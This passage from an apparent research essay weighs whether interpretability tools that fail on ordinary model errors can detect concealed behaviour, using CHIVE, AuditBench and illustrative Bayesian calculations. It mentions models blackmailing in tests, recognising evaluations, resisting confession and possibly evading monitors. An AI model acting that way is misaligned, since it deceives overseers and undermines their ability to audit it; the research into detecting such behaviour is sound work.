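This demand applies to every position in the dispute. For harmful requests, the rival method is an ordinary probe, and for the shutdown case it is reading the model's reasoning. Marks's cases are designed so that the rival methods are weak, but researchers still need to try them. If a model recognises evaluations, a fair test would also include the most realistic scenario a team could build with the same time and money.

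Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, also uses practical tasks, but mostly as a final check, because researchers may have to explore before they know what to measure. His team had to do this when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. Searching for the intervention that caused the most misbehaviour could have led the team to one that simply made the model worse. Suppressing remarks about tests wasn't a sufficient target either, because several interventions removed the remarks completely without making the model more likely to blackmail anyone.

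### Does a score replace understanding?

Others think the emphasis on tasks is itself a mistake. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh distinguishes between judging research by whether it taught researchers something about how a model works and judging it by whether it improved a chosen number. Interpretability methods have extra overhead because they use a model's internals, which puts them at a disadvantage when they are compared on that number with methods that don't. Yogesh fears that only projects that win this comparison will continue, whether or not they taught anyone anything.

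Yogesh uses NLAs as an example of tools that may fail on both counts. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description, and the description may include things the activation doesn't contain. This is a real weakness, but Yogesh's verdict is too harsh. Steering with an edited NLA description changed a planned rhyme about half the time, so the descriptions capture something about how the model works.

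Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares fixing a model without understanding it to changing software settings at random until a program works again. Such a fix may stop working at any time, and nobody will know why. A developer who understands the model has a better idea of which changes would break the fix. Gao also argues that ambitious research can get good feedback, for example by checking whether it finds simpler circuits that still faithfully describe the model.

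Richard Ngo, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that people can rarely predict how an important discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have justified their work by its practical effects, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do and worries that they may spend months on a question without noticing that they have learned nothing important.

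These critics have a good argument against relying on scores alone, but it isn't a reason to prefer safety-relevant tests to ordinary ones. If anything, predicting ordinary errors measures understanding more directly. A developer can make a model blackmail people less often without knowing why it did so, but would find it harder to predict the effects of a hundred different edits without knowing something about the model. Still, a high score doesn't guarantee that any person understands the model. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen to predict the effects of edits almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did, and nobody learned how Qwen works as a result.

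### From failure on ordinary errors to failure on concealed behaviour

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested gave no uplift on ordinary errors. To conclude that the same tools won't help with concealed behaviour, one has to assume roughly the following:

1. CHIVE would have detected a useful tool.
2. Explaining concealed behaviour requires the same ability as explaining ordinary errors.
3. Concealed behaviour is at least as hard for the tool to read.
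4. The transcript is about as informative in both cases, so a tool has to beat an equally strong baseline.

The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good. The null result held across several predictors, settings and prompts, and the models trained on CHIVE's data showed that some improvement over the baseline was possible.

The second assumption is partly true. "The model refused because it recognised a test" contains two claims, that the model recognised the test and that this made it refuse. CHIVE never tested whether tools can find a concept that is missing from the transcript, so it gives little reason to doubt that a tool could support the first claim. It does give reason to doubt that a tool could support the second, because a tool that can't tell whether a parameter name caused a mistake probably can't tell whether a suspicion caused a refusal. Investigators also often take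 readings after the model has acted, which makes this harder because a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

It is unclear whether the third assumption holds. Marks's cases are hard for people who can see only inputs and outputs, but they may not be hard for a tool that reads activations. A model might even represent a sophisticated plan more clearly than a slip in arithmetic. But the white-box tools in AuditBench did worse on models trained more strongly against confessing. This is evidence that concealment can make tools less effective, although the training method may have caused the difference.

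The fourth assumption is the weakest. In CHIVE, the transcript alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, and the hints in the NLA descriptions, which gave 0.60 on their own, added almost nothing to it. If a transcript revealed nothing about the cause, the baseline would be 0.5, and a tool that reached 0.60 would be a small improvement. But the NLA's hints may have come largely from the transcript, in which case they would also disappear when the transcript revealed nothing.

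### How far should a null result lower confidence?

A calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. All the probabilities here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a tool is useful on hard cases. They also think a null result on ordinary errors is 60% likely if the tool is useful on hard cases and 95% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their belief after a null result should be

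(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.300 / 0.775 ≈ 0.39

So their confidence falls from 50% to about 39%. Now suppose they think that ordinary errors require quite different abilities, so that even a tool that is useful on hard cases would fail on them 90% of the time. Then

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.450 / 0.925 ≈ 0.49

The same null result now hardly matters. This one figure could account for most of the disagreement between people who find CHIVE discouraging and people who don't. The right figure should also depend on what the tool is for. The lower figure seems more reasonable for a tool meant to show why a model did something, and the higher one for a tool meant to detect an unspoken suspicion.

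With the figures from the first calculation, a second independent null result would lower confidence further, to about 29%. But failures are often related, and counting related failures as independent would exaggerate the evidence. For example, SAEs didn't help in either CHIVE or Pando, possibly for the same reason, since they mostly show what a model represents and not which part of it matters.

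### What would success on ordinary errors show?

Under the first set of figures, uplift in CHIVE would be strong evidence that a tool is useful on hard cases. A useful tool would give uplift 40% of the time and one that isn't useful would do so only 5% of the time, so confidence that the tool is useful would rise from 50% to 0.200 / 0.225, or about 89%.

The 5% is probably too low, because a tool could explain ordinary errors in a way that doesn't carry over. For example, an attribution method might correctly highlight `max` and `min` in Gemma's prompt, but it may have no word to highlight when a model refuses a request because of a suspicion that the prompt never mentions. If tools with no use on hard cases succeeded on ordinary errors 30% of the time, success would raise confidence only to 0.200 / 0.350, or about 57%, and a null result would lower it only to about 46%.

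Greenblatt and Shlegeris point out that GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, gets most of the way to GPT-4's score on a common measure of how well a model predicts text. An explanation that accounted for 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only simple abilities that GPT-2 also has, and none of those that make GPT-4 more dangerous. Nanda replied that the important differences may be concentrated in a few places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. Either way, a high average score on ordinary errors could hide failure on the few that resemble a concealed plan, so researchers would need to report those separately.

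Ordinary errors also don't adapt to the tool. There is no reason to expect Gemma to disguise the effect of a parameter name, but a model with information about a monitor might act to evade it. A tool needs to be tested against models that do this before anyone can rely on it to catch them.

Success would still show that a tool that only reads activations can identify which part of a prompt caused a behaviour, which is currently in doubt. That would help fix everyday mistakes and make causal claims in system cards more credible. Researchers could then make the same questions gradually harder by hiding more of the transcript from investigators with and without the tool. If the uplift grew as the transcript became less informative, the tool would be a better candidate for cases where the transcript doesn't contain the answer. Researchers could also try this with current tools, which gave no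 uplift on full transcripts but might still help on partial ones.
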